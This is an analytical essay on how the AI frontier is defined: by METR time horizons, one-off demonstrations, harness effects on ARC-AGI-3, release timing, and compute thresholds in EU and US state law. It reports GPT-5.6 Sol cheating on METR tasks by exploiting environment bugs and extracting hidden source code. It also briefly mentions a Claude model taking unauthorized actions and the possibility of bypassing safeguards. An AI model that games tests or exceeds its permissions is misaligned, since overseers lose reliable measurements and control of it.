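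Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is harsher. It estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks from HCAST, the suite's largest source, carry some risk of contamination, and that solutions to about a third can be found in training data. METR's own count is lower, with statements and solutions public for 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the current suite. When METR excluded public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, which is somewhat reassuring. If memorised answers were driving the trend, excluding those tasks should have lowered the horizons of more models than Opus 4.6.

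### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and the abilities that matter for automating AI research. It estimates both time horizons and METR's own index, the MCI. The new suite includes tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage.

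On tasks that a program can grade, the exponential growth continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, with task length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The claim is third-hand and has no success rate attached, so it can't be compared with the 12-hour and one-hour figures for Opus 4.6.

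The models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of these evaluations useful, yet they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Newsroom America reports both verdicts without reconciling them. Perhaps an evaluation can be competently designed without being one that METR would want to run. In any case, the models had improved at a task that no program can mark, which counts against the idea that progress is confined to coding and mathematics.

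The update's title also states that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because testing long tasks is expensive. Timing five people on a two-week task means paying for ten weeks of skilled work to place one point on the graph. Judgement tasks are also hard to score, because somebody has to read the answers and experts may disagree about them. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish.

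Models also cheat more, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run on the same harness. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted such attempts. There is no obviously right way to count them, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly.

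### Test tasks and ordinary work

Records set on clean, self-contained tasks may not carry over to a workplace. OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents complete, without human intervention, research tasks that staff delegate to them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

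Using the middle of each range as the task length, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for the two October figures. This rough estimate agrees fairly well with Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, whose numbers imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. Naam compared the companies' internal data with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

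Naam concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. The gap is real, but it probably overstates the difference in ability. METR's professionals start each task without knowing the code, and someone who already knows it might do a "12-hour" task in a fraction of the time. Some delegated tasks may also have been impossible or badly explained, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. None of this seems likely to account for a factor of 33 on its own.

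Averages also hide how unevenly the same agents perform across tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's data that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that top Epoch's index.

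The difference between best and typical performance matters when a company announces a milestone. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is thus using the demonstration account to measure its progress. The claim is compatible with an October success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours if "can" means "sometimes does", but most people who hire an intern mean something stronger by the word.

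### What a single achievement proves

The clearest demonstrations come from mathematics. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices needs about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI had published a method that achieves this speed in October, and that outside researchers have since proved that result again. The November paper added the lower limit, which shows that no method can have a smaller exponent.

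As evidence of capability, this result avoids the two worst weaknesses of benchmarks. The model cannot have memorised the answer, because nobody had it, and many researchers expected the exponent to be 2. The fairness of the scoring doesn't matter either, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of how it was found. Both points also apply to the unit distance result. The two results are evidence against the view that AI systems can only recombine known answers.

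Results on hard tasks are much weaker evidence of how systems usually perform than of what they can do at best. Outsiders see the problems that a company solved but rarely learn how many it tried. Published results can also contain mistakes. OpenAI published a batch of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, and by the next day it had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI deserves credit for the quick corrections, but a count of its achievements made on the evening of 6 October would have been too high.

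The number of attempts matters even more. If a system has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Reporting that one success would be honest, but a reader who took it as typical would overestimate the system's success rate by a factor of fifty. Even a success on a single attempt, announced beforehand, rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

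The low success rate matters less when right answers are easy to recognise. A proof checker can quickly reject bad proofs, so a system that succeeds 2% of the time is nearly as useful as one that succeeds on the first attempt, if the owner can pay for the attempts. There is no such checker for choosing a research direction. A hundred proposals of which two are good may be worse than none, because a senior researcher has to read them all. This is probably a large part of why AI systems have resolved famous conjectures while METR's staff still found no use for the evaluations that AI systems designed.

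Repeating attempts also has limits. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and more attempts of the same kind might not have helped with those.

The record should also include cost, for the same reason. The Navier–Stokes result took thousands of agents, so it shows what OpenAI could do with its own computers that week. A university with the same model and an ordinary budget could not have repeated it. A statement of the demonstrated frontier should therefore give the task, the system, the number of attempts and the cost, though few announcements include all four.

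### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 raise the question of what exactly holds a record. The benchmark consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public.

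ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

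| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

All twelve runs used the same weights, but scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. The harness affected scores far more than the effort setting did. Astra scored well above its best Standard harness result when it ran at the lowest effort setting in the Provider Adapter harness, and it cost less.

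OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as a kind of deception, since OpenAI had used the figure to declare the era of artificial general intelligence. The complaint about the declaration is fair, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. But the headline goes too far. The model did the reasoning, and the second harness kept it from losing its earlier reasoning. The harness didn't contain the rules of the games or a program for solving them.

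Other harnesses contribute more to the results. In a third setup, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, which it used to build maze solvers and planners for particular games. ARC Prize says those results reflect the model and its tools together, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

On the demonstration account, the system holds the frontier because it did the work. A model can hold it only in a derived sense, as the part that the best known system depends on. This matters in practice because a company can improve the harness in an afternoon without changing the weights, and that improvement won't count under a law based on training compute. A common harness is still better for comparing companies, because it keeps differences between harnesses from affecting the results. ARC Prize now publishes both figures with labels, which seems right, since 62.7%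 and 99.9% measure different things.

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. Forgetting hurts performance in a long game, so a harness that affects memory has an unusually large effect. When METR moved its time-horizon tests from one evaluation platform to another, horizons on the same tasks changed much less. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 went from 94 minutes to 78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, both changes well within the margins of error.

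### When a failure proves little

Although a success shows that an ability exists, a model may also have abilities that nobody has shown. Before Astra came out, OpenAI reran the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 with two settings that its own products already used, retained reasoning and compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Someone who had read only the official result would have underestimated the model by a factor of nearly three.

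Small samples can also understate what a model can do. If a model fails a task in all six of METR's runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 39%, by the usual 95% standard. A company that wants to automate its accounts would reject a model with a success rate of either 39% or zero, but the difference matters a lot to someone worried about an attack on a power grid. A refusal also doesn't show that a model is unable to do a task, so testers of cyber abilities often switch safeguards off. Sometimes nobody has tested the model. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and at its May update it had no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

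A failure is good evidence that a model lacks a capability when testers have tried several harnesses, allowed a large budget and checked that the model was attempting the task. It can also be good evidence when the score is so low that better elicitation would hardly matter. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. If better settings had tripled the first score, as they later did for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would still have been about 1.3%. It was reasonable to conclude in May that the best public models could not play these games, but that conclusion was soon out of date. With the better settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, not far below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, and Astra came close to a perfect score.

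## The frontier as what companies have released

The release account defines the frontier as the best model any company has released. This definition suits people with a practical interest in AI, because a proof produced by an internal model doesn't help a hospital or a programmer who cannot use that model. A company can move this frontier just by releasing a model it finished months ago.

People use releases to define the frontier in three ways. The narrowest definition is the best model anyone can use. Another places a company at the frontier if it keeps releasing leading models, even in weeks when a rival's model is slightly better. The loosest includes any model close enough in time to the best, so many models can be at the frontier at once.

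Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November 2026, counts as frontier under some definitions but not others. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) promised "frontier-level intelligence" at a lower cost. Artificial Analysis ranked the model third, so it wasn't the best model available. But it was close enough to the leaders to justify "frontier-level", and Google had a fair claim to be a frontier company because it had held first place earlier that month.

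### Who counts as "anyone"

Companies often release a model in stages. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected users on 30 September and opened it to paying users about two weeks later, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). It also restricted access to Gemini 4 Carbon, launching it on 28 October to a few cybersecurity organisations and partners first. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon a score of 59 at launch, the highest of any model and 9 points above Argon.

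On 28 October, Carbon was at the frontier by the benchmark account but outside it by the release account. The difference was small for the public, because Claude Opus 5.5 was only a point behind. It was much larger for Google's customers, who had to keep using Argon.

A company may limit access to a model because it is too expensive to offer to everyone, not because the company considers it dangerous. Huxiu reports that Google was developing a distilled version of Carbon, meaning a smaller model trained to imitate it, to balance quality against cost and speed for a billion users. Developers who tried Carbon found that it generated text two to four times more slowly.

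Anthropic held a model back for safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the months between, Anthropic limited access to a few partners that were using the models to strengthen cyber defences. Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

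Public rankings did not show that lead. Huxiu reported that in April, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 shared first place on Artificial Analysis's index. By then, Anthropic had had a stronger class of model for about two months. Google and OpenAI may have had stronger models too, so the order of the three companies that month is unknown.

A company may also release a different version of a model from the one it keeps. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes Mythos 5 as Fable without safeguards. Anthropic released Fable but decided that Mythos 5 posed too great a cyber risk to release publicly. The public therefore got a model that refuses to do some of what it can do. How much of that raw capability people can use depends on how easily they can bypass the safeguards, and the newsletter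 raises the possibility that this is easy.

Governments may see a model before the public does. The week before Fable came out, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release. If a company complies, each of its new models is at least 30 days old when the public gets it.

### Twelve months as the margin

If the frontier includes models that are close in time to the best, its definition needs a time limit. Two definitions use a year. One comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit that works on the safety and security of advanced AI and needs a definition to decide which firms can join. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use a range of ordinary benchmarks or assessments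 of high-risk capabilities. The Forum made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more firms could contribute.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that independent auditors check companies' safety claims using information that the companies don't publish. It counts general-purpose models and systems as frontier AI if their performance is no more than a year behind the best "on a broad suite of general capability benchmarks".

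Neither definition requires a frontier model to be public. Under the Forum's definition, a model stops being frontier once another model at least as good has been in wide use for twelve months, so release matters only for the older models it is compared against. Under the auditing definition, a system stops being frontier twelve months after a better one appears, but it is unclear whether an internal model can count as the better one. If it can, a model that Mythos overtook in February 2026 would stop being frontier in February 2027. Under the Forum's definition, Mythos would not have that effect until June 2027, because the twelve months start with wide deployment.

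The table applies both definitions, and the narrow claim about the best model anyone can use, to some hard cases.

| Case | Best model anyone can use | Better than all models in wide use for a year | At most a year behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that leads the field | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leading model open only to selected users | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model three months behind | No | Yes | Yes |
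| Narrow specialist, such as a program that designs toxins | No | No | No |
| General model with average scores but unmatched at cyberattacks | No | Yes | No |
| Old model in a new harness that brings it close to the best | No | No | Yes |

The unreleased leading model qualifies under both twelve-month definitions, but only if someone tests it. The auditing proposal would allow this by giving auditors access to internal systems. Under the Forum's definition, outsiders have to rely on what the developer reports.

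The open-weight model also qualifies under both. Although it is three months behind overall, it can still lead on a particular test. When Carbon took first place on the index, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on a large test of business projects, with a rating of 1678 to Carbon's 1609. However, most of the auditing proposal concerns closed models, so an open-weight model could count as frontier AI and still fall outside much of the scheme.

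Neither definition covers a toxin-design program, however dangerous, because it is not general-purpose. The definitions differ on a general-purpose model with one exceptional and dangerous skill. The Forum accepts high-risk assessments as an alternative to ordinary benchmarks, so the model can qualify on that skill alone. The auditing definition uses only general benchmarks, though its appendix suggests adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

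They also differ on the old model in a new harness, because the Forum's definition covers only models. This case is plausible, since two changes of settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. However, a harness would have to help on many kinds of test to change a system's standing here.

A margin in months lets in much weaker systems when progress is fast than when it is slow. Suppose the margin is a year and the best score on an unchanging index rises from 40 to 60 in that time. Any system that scores at least 40 then counts as frontier. If the best score rises only from 58 to 60, a system needs at least 58. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a slowdown would therefore leave very few systems in scope. That would probably be true only at first, because if the leaders stayed at 60, their followers would eventually catch up and all of them would count.

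*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. At the current pace, a twelve-month rule therefore includes nearly every serious competitor. It can help in choosing whom to audit or invite to a safety forum, but it can't determine who leads.

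### Four models in seven weeks

Claims that a company is at the frontier often rest on how frequently it releases new models. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. The others were Argon, Carbon and, apparently, Hydrogen.

Rapid releases can be a sign of rapid research. Carbon came out four weeks after Argon and scored 9 points higher on an outside test, at the same standard price per token and almost the same cost per task. New names and marketing can't produce a gain that large. But Google may have developed the two models at the same time, in which case the gain took longer than four weeks.

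Neon scored only one point more than Carbon, but it cost about 17% less per task and produced text nearly twice as fast. Customers would reasonably call that progress, but it doesn't extend what AI can do.

The cadence also depends on where one starts counting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that Argon was Google's first proprietary model above its smaller Flash class in more than seven months. From Argon to Neon, Google released a model every 16 days on average. If the wait before Argon is included, the same four models came out about once every nine weeks. Most of the improvement seems to have come with the long wait, since Argon beat Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 23 points. (Those were points on an earlier version of the index, so the comparison with Carbon's 9 is rough.)

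Even the gap between two launches can be unclear. Huxiu asked why Google's flagship had a shelf life of only 15 days, counting from the day paying users got Argon. The gap was 28 days if counted from Argon's first limited launch.

Naming also affects the count, because a company that trains one base model for longer can present the result as an update or as a new model. Huxiu quotes a user who wished Google had skipped Argon. Without Argon, Google would have released three models by 18 November instead of four, but its best model would have been just as good.

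Splitting a model line into several sizes or price classes has a similar effect, because one generation then provides several launches. By early September, Google had released four Flash models in 106 days, but its best model ranked only tenth on the index.

Competition and the financial calendar also influence release dates. Google announced Carbon about three hours before the quarterly earnings call of its parent company, Alphabet. Neon came out the day after Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was second on the index. These may be coincidences, but companies choose launch dates for business reasons, so the dates are weak evidence of when the research happened. A run of releases is better evidence of research speed if each model clearly beats the last on the same tests and the gains continue for a year or so.

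### Anthropic's pause and delay

Releases track capability only if companies release their best models soon after making them. On 30 November, Amodei announced measures that weaken this link. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which pushed back some launches. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, weren't yet good enough for more capable models, and the pause is to last until it improves them.

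Separately, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how well a model follows people's intentions and values. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company may extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to safety projects.

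News reports tended to treat the two decisions as one. Johnson's article describes the six weeks as a delay to a public release. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, does the same, although her text describes a delay in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports the release pause correctly.

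During the release pause, Anthropic's public models stay the same while its internal ones can keep improving. The training delay leaves all current models available and postpones one that the public would probably not have seen for months. A forecaster who counted only releases would notice the pause at once and might mistake it for a slowdown in research, but would notice the training delay much later, if at all.

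Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Internal use matters because companies use their strongest models to build the next ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for this, and Nolan reports that Amodei wants a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. If the frontier is defined as what companies have released, none of this internal work takes place at the frontier, even though it helps determine what they can release next.

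Other companies hold models back too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic give some models to selected partners first and have slowed or paused some releases and training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggests that the two companies could release models on different timelines because they manage risk differently. The company that releases first may therefore have a lower safety bar, or it may just have had its safeguards ready sooner.

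### What can be said for counting releases

The best argument for the release account is that outsiders can check it. When Google released Neon, Artificial Analysis could publish its score, speed and cost the same day, and any customer could try it. The delayed training run is much harder to verify. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a pretence. That is plausible, but the absence of a leak is much weaker evidence than running the model oneself.

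This advantage may shrink. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. If other companies do the same and the evaluators can publish what they find, outsiders will also have some evidence about internal models.

Most people encounter AI through released models. A teacher dealing with AI-written homework or a company deciding whether to automate its customer service is affected by the models people can use. For questions about how AI is changing work or education this year, the best widely available model is therefore probably a better guide than the best model in existence. Release can also reveal abilities and failures that internal testing missed, because millions of users will try things that a company's testers never thought of.

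What companies have released is a poor guide to danger, because unreleased models can do harm too, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that tests of public products will become less informative. Companies may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, or offer versions with fewer guardrails only to certain customers.

The gap could also become permanent. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, Faisal (2026) describes a debate among staff at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models in-house, stop training them, or take a middle course and offer narrower products with limited outside access. Neither company has announced a choice. If they kept the models in-house or sold only narrower products, the best public model would increasingly reflect what companies were willing to sell rather than what they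 could build.

The measured lag between two models depends on the starting date. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. GLM-5.3 took about four months to come close if we count from the general release of the Mythos-class models, and eight if we count from when Anthropic first had them. Neither figure is a good estimate of China's overall lag, because this is a near match on one skill.

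Defining the frontier by what companies have released can also reward haste, because a company that spends longer on testing can lose its place to one that releases a better model first. In February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without the right safeguards, could help people create bioweapons. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the release was days away, and Anthropic was hurrying to keep up with competitors who were rushing out their own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the general problem as a conflict of interest, in which safety teams come under pressure to narrow their checks or approve a model early to meet a deadline.

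Amodei (2026) accepts part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices more strongly, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade. He thinks that Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low, and that a company can influence others from second place.

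Investors don't always punish delay, but recent movements in Anthropic's and Alphabet's share prices aren't good evidence of how they respond to releases. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after Amodei's announcement, but rumours were circulating that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Alphabet's fell by more than 10% at one point in after-hours trading on the day that Carbon took first place, but the company had just reported disappointing advertising revenue and negative free cash flow.

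A partial remedy would be to record three dates for each model: when the company first had it, when selected users got it, and when the public did. Companies generally announce the last two. The first is harder to find, although Amodei gave it for the Mythos-class models.

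## The frontier as a legal threshold on training compute

Lawmakers who want to act before a model is released, or even tested, have turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. These are counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication. Under this definition, a model is at the frontier if its training compute exceeds a legal threshold. The definition is absolute, and it applies to the model regardless of any harness later put around it.

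Developers know a model's training compute early because they have to reserve the chips before training starts. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate this compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate reaches the EU's threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. Pretraining loss, an alternative indicator, is known only once the run is under way.

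*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that compute is a single quantity that people can measure and verify. According to the paper, the main weakness of compute is that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A compute threshold can therefore easily stop tracking the risk that lawmakers care about.

### The EU and three American states

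The closest category to frontier AI in the EU's AI Act is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model belongs to this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* (official text as consolidated to 27 July 2026). The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

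A developer can contest that presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the European Commission holds that the risk remains and the developer must still manage it. In effect, the EU classifies models by raw capability and uses compute as a first guess. The Act defines high-impact capabilities in nearly the same words the UK government uses to define frontier AI, but the Commission says explicitly that the qualifying level will rise as models improve.

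California's SB 53 is simpler. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. A "large" frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including revenue from affiliated companies.

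New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold and revenue condition. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the first version entirely. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

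| Law | Line (operations) | Who has the heaviest duties | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Every provider of a model in the class | Developers can contest the label, and the Commission can designate models below the line |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A state department reviews the definitions every year |
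| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state is exempt |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large developers need a yearly independent audit |

In the bill that became the Illinois law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028.

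In California, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents. Only those that also meet the revenue condition must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would be exempt from these additional duties, even if it had trained the largest model in the world.

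### A worked estimate

Suppose a company plans a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and wants to train it on 20 trillion tokens of text. The standard estimate, which the Commission also gives, is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, so another 4. For the planned model:

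6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25

This amount of compute is nearly five times the EU threshold and just under half the American one. EU law would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, while California law would not classify it as a frontier model.

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 20,000 of them would take about 56 days to complete the planned run.

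Now suppose the company follows pretraining with reinforcement learning that takes another 6 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.08 × 10^26, so the model crosses the American threshold too. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. That margin doesn't matter for the pretraining figure, which is far above the EU's threshold, but it puts the new total anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^26. A developer and a state official could therefore honestly disagree about whether the law applies.

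The formula is meant for dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. Many models now use only some of their parameters for each token. If the planned model used a tenth of its parameters per token, its pretraining would take about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds, even though it would have the same total number of parameters.

The rules also differ on what to count. The European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The much shorter American definitions cover the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning,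 or other material modifications", but don't mention generated data.

The most important exclusion is probably the one for distillation. In the EU, the compute used to train a large model doesn't count towards a small model trained to imitate it. A company could therefore train a large model with 10^26 operations and sell a distilled copy that has much of its ability but stays below 10^25. The EU could still designate the copy. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that the first version of New York's law covered distilled models, but the March amendments removed that provision.

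The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the planned model, including its reinforcement learning, that threshold would be 3.6 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

### Better algorithms and bigger training runs

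Critics say that a fixed line becomes too high over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that once took 10^26 operations to reach would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. At that point, an equally dangerous model would fall below even the EU's line.

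Others say the threshold becomes too low because training runs keep growing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set it at 10^26 operations, when no model on the market had reached that level. Maldonado says Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to reach it. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that only a handful of models had done so by mid-2026. Both sources cite a projection of roughly 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

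Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made the most detailed forecast. They first projected the total compute for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They then divided this share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect 103–306 models above 10^25 operations (median 165) and 45–148 above 10^26 (median 81). When they wrote, in April 2025, there were about 30 models above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26.

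These estimates aren't forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. Kumar and Manning point out that some of the models will be available only in China, and that image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. Their database leaves out less notable models, which lowers the estimates. The number of models will grow faster than the number of companies with legal duties, since one company can release several models a year and write one safety framework for all of them.

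The two complaints are hard to fix together. Raising the threshold would keep the group of regulated models small, but it would exempt more of the capable models trained with little compute. Lowering it would do the reverse. Which error is worse depends on whether the law is meant to cover the leading models or the dangerous ones. If it is meant for the leading models, then models whose abilities now take little compute to achieve are no longer at the frontier and should drop out. If it is meant for dangerous models, they should stay in, and a list of 200 may be exactly right.

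California chose to regulate the leaders, at least for now. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature refers to the "very most advanced" systems and the wish to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but concedes that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The compute threshold suits that aim fairly well in the short run, but it will become less suitable each year unless someone changes it.

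The EU can do that more easily. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the legislature would have to pass them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first two criteria favour compute. The third favours it only partly, because outsiders may be able to see a company's data centres but not how much of their work is training.

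### Compute and gains that the count leaves out

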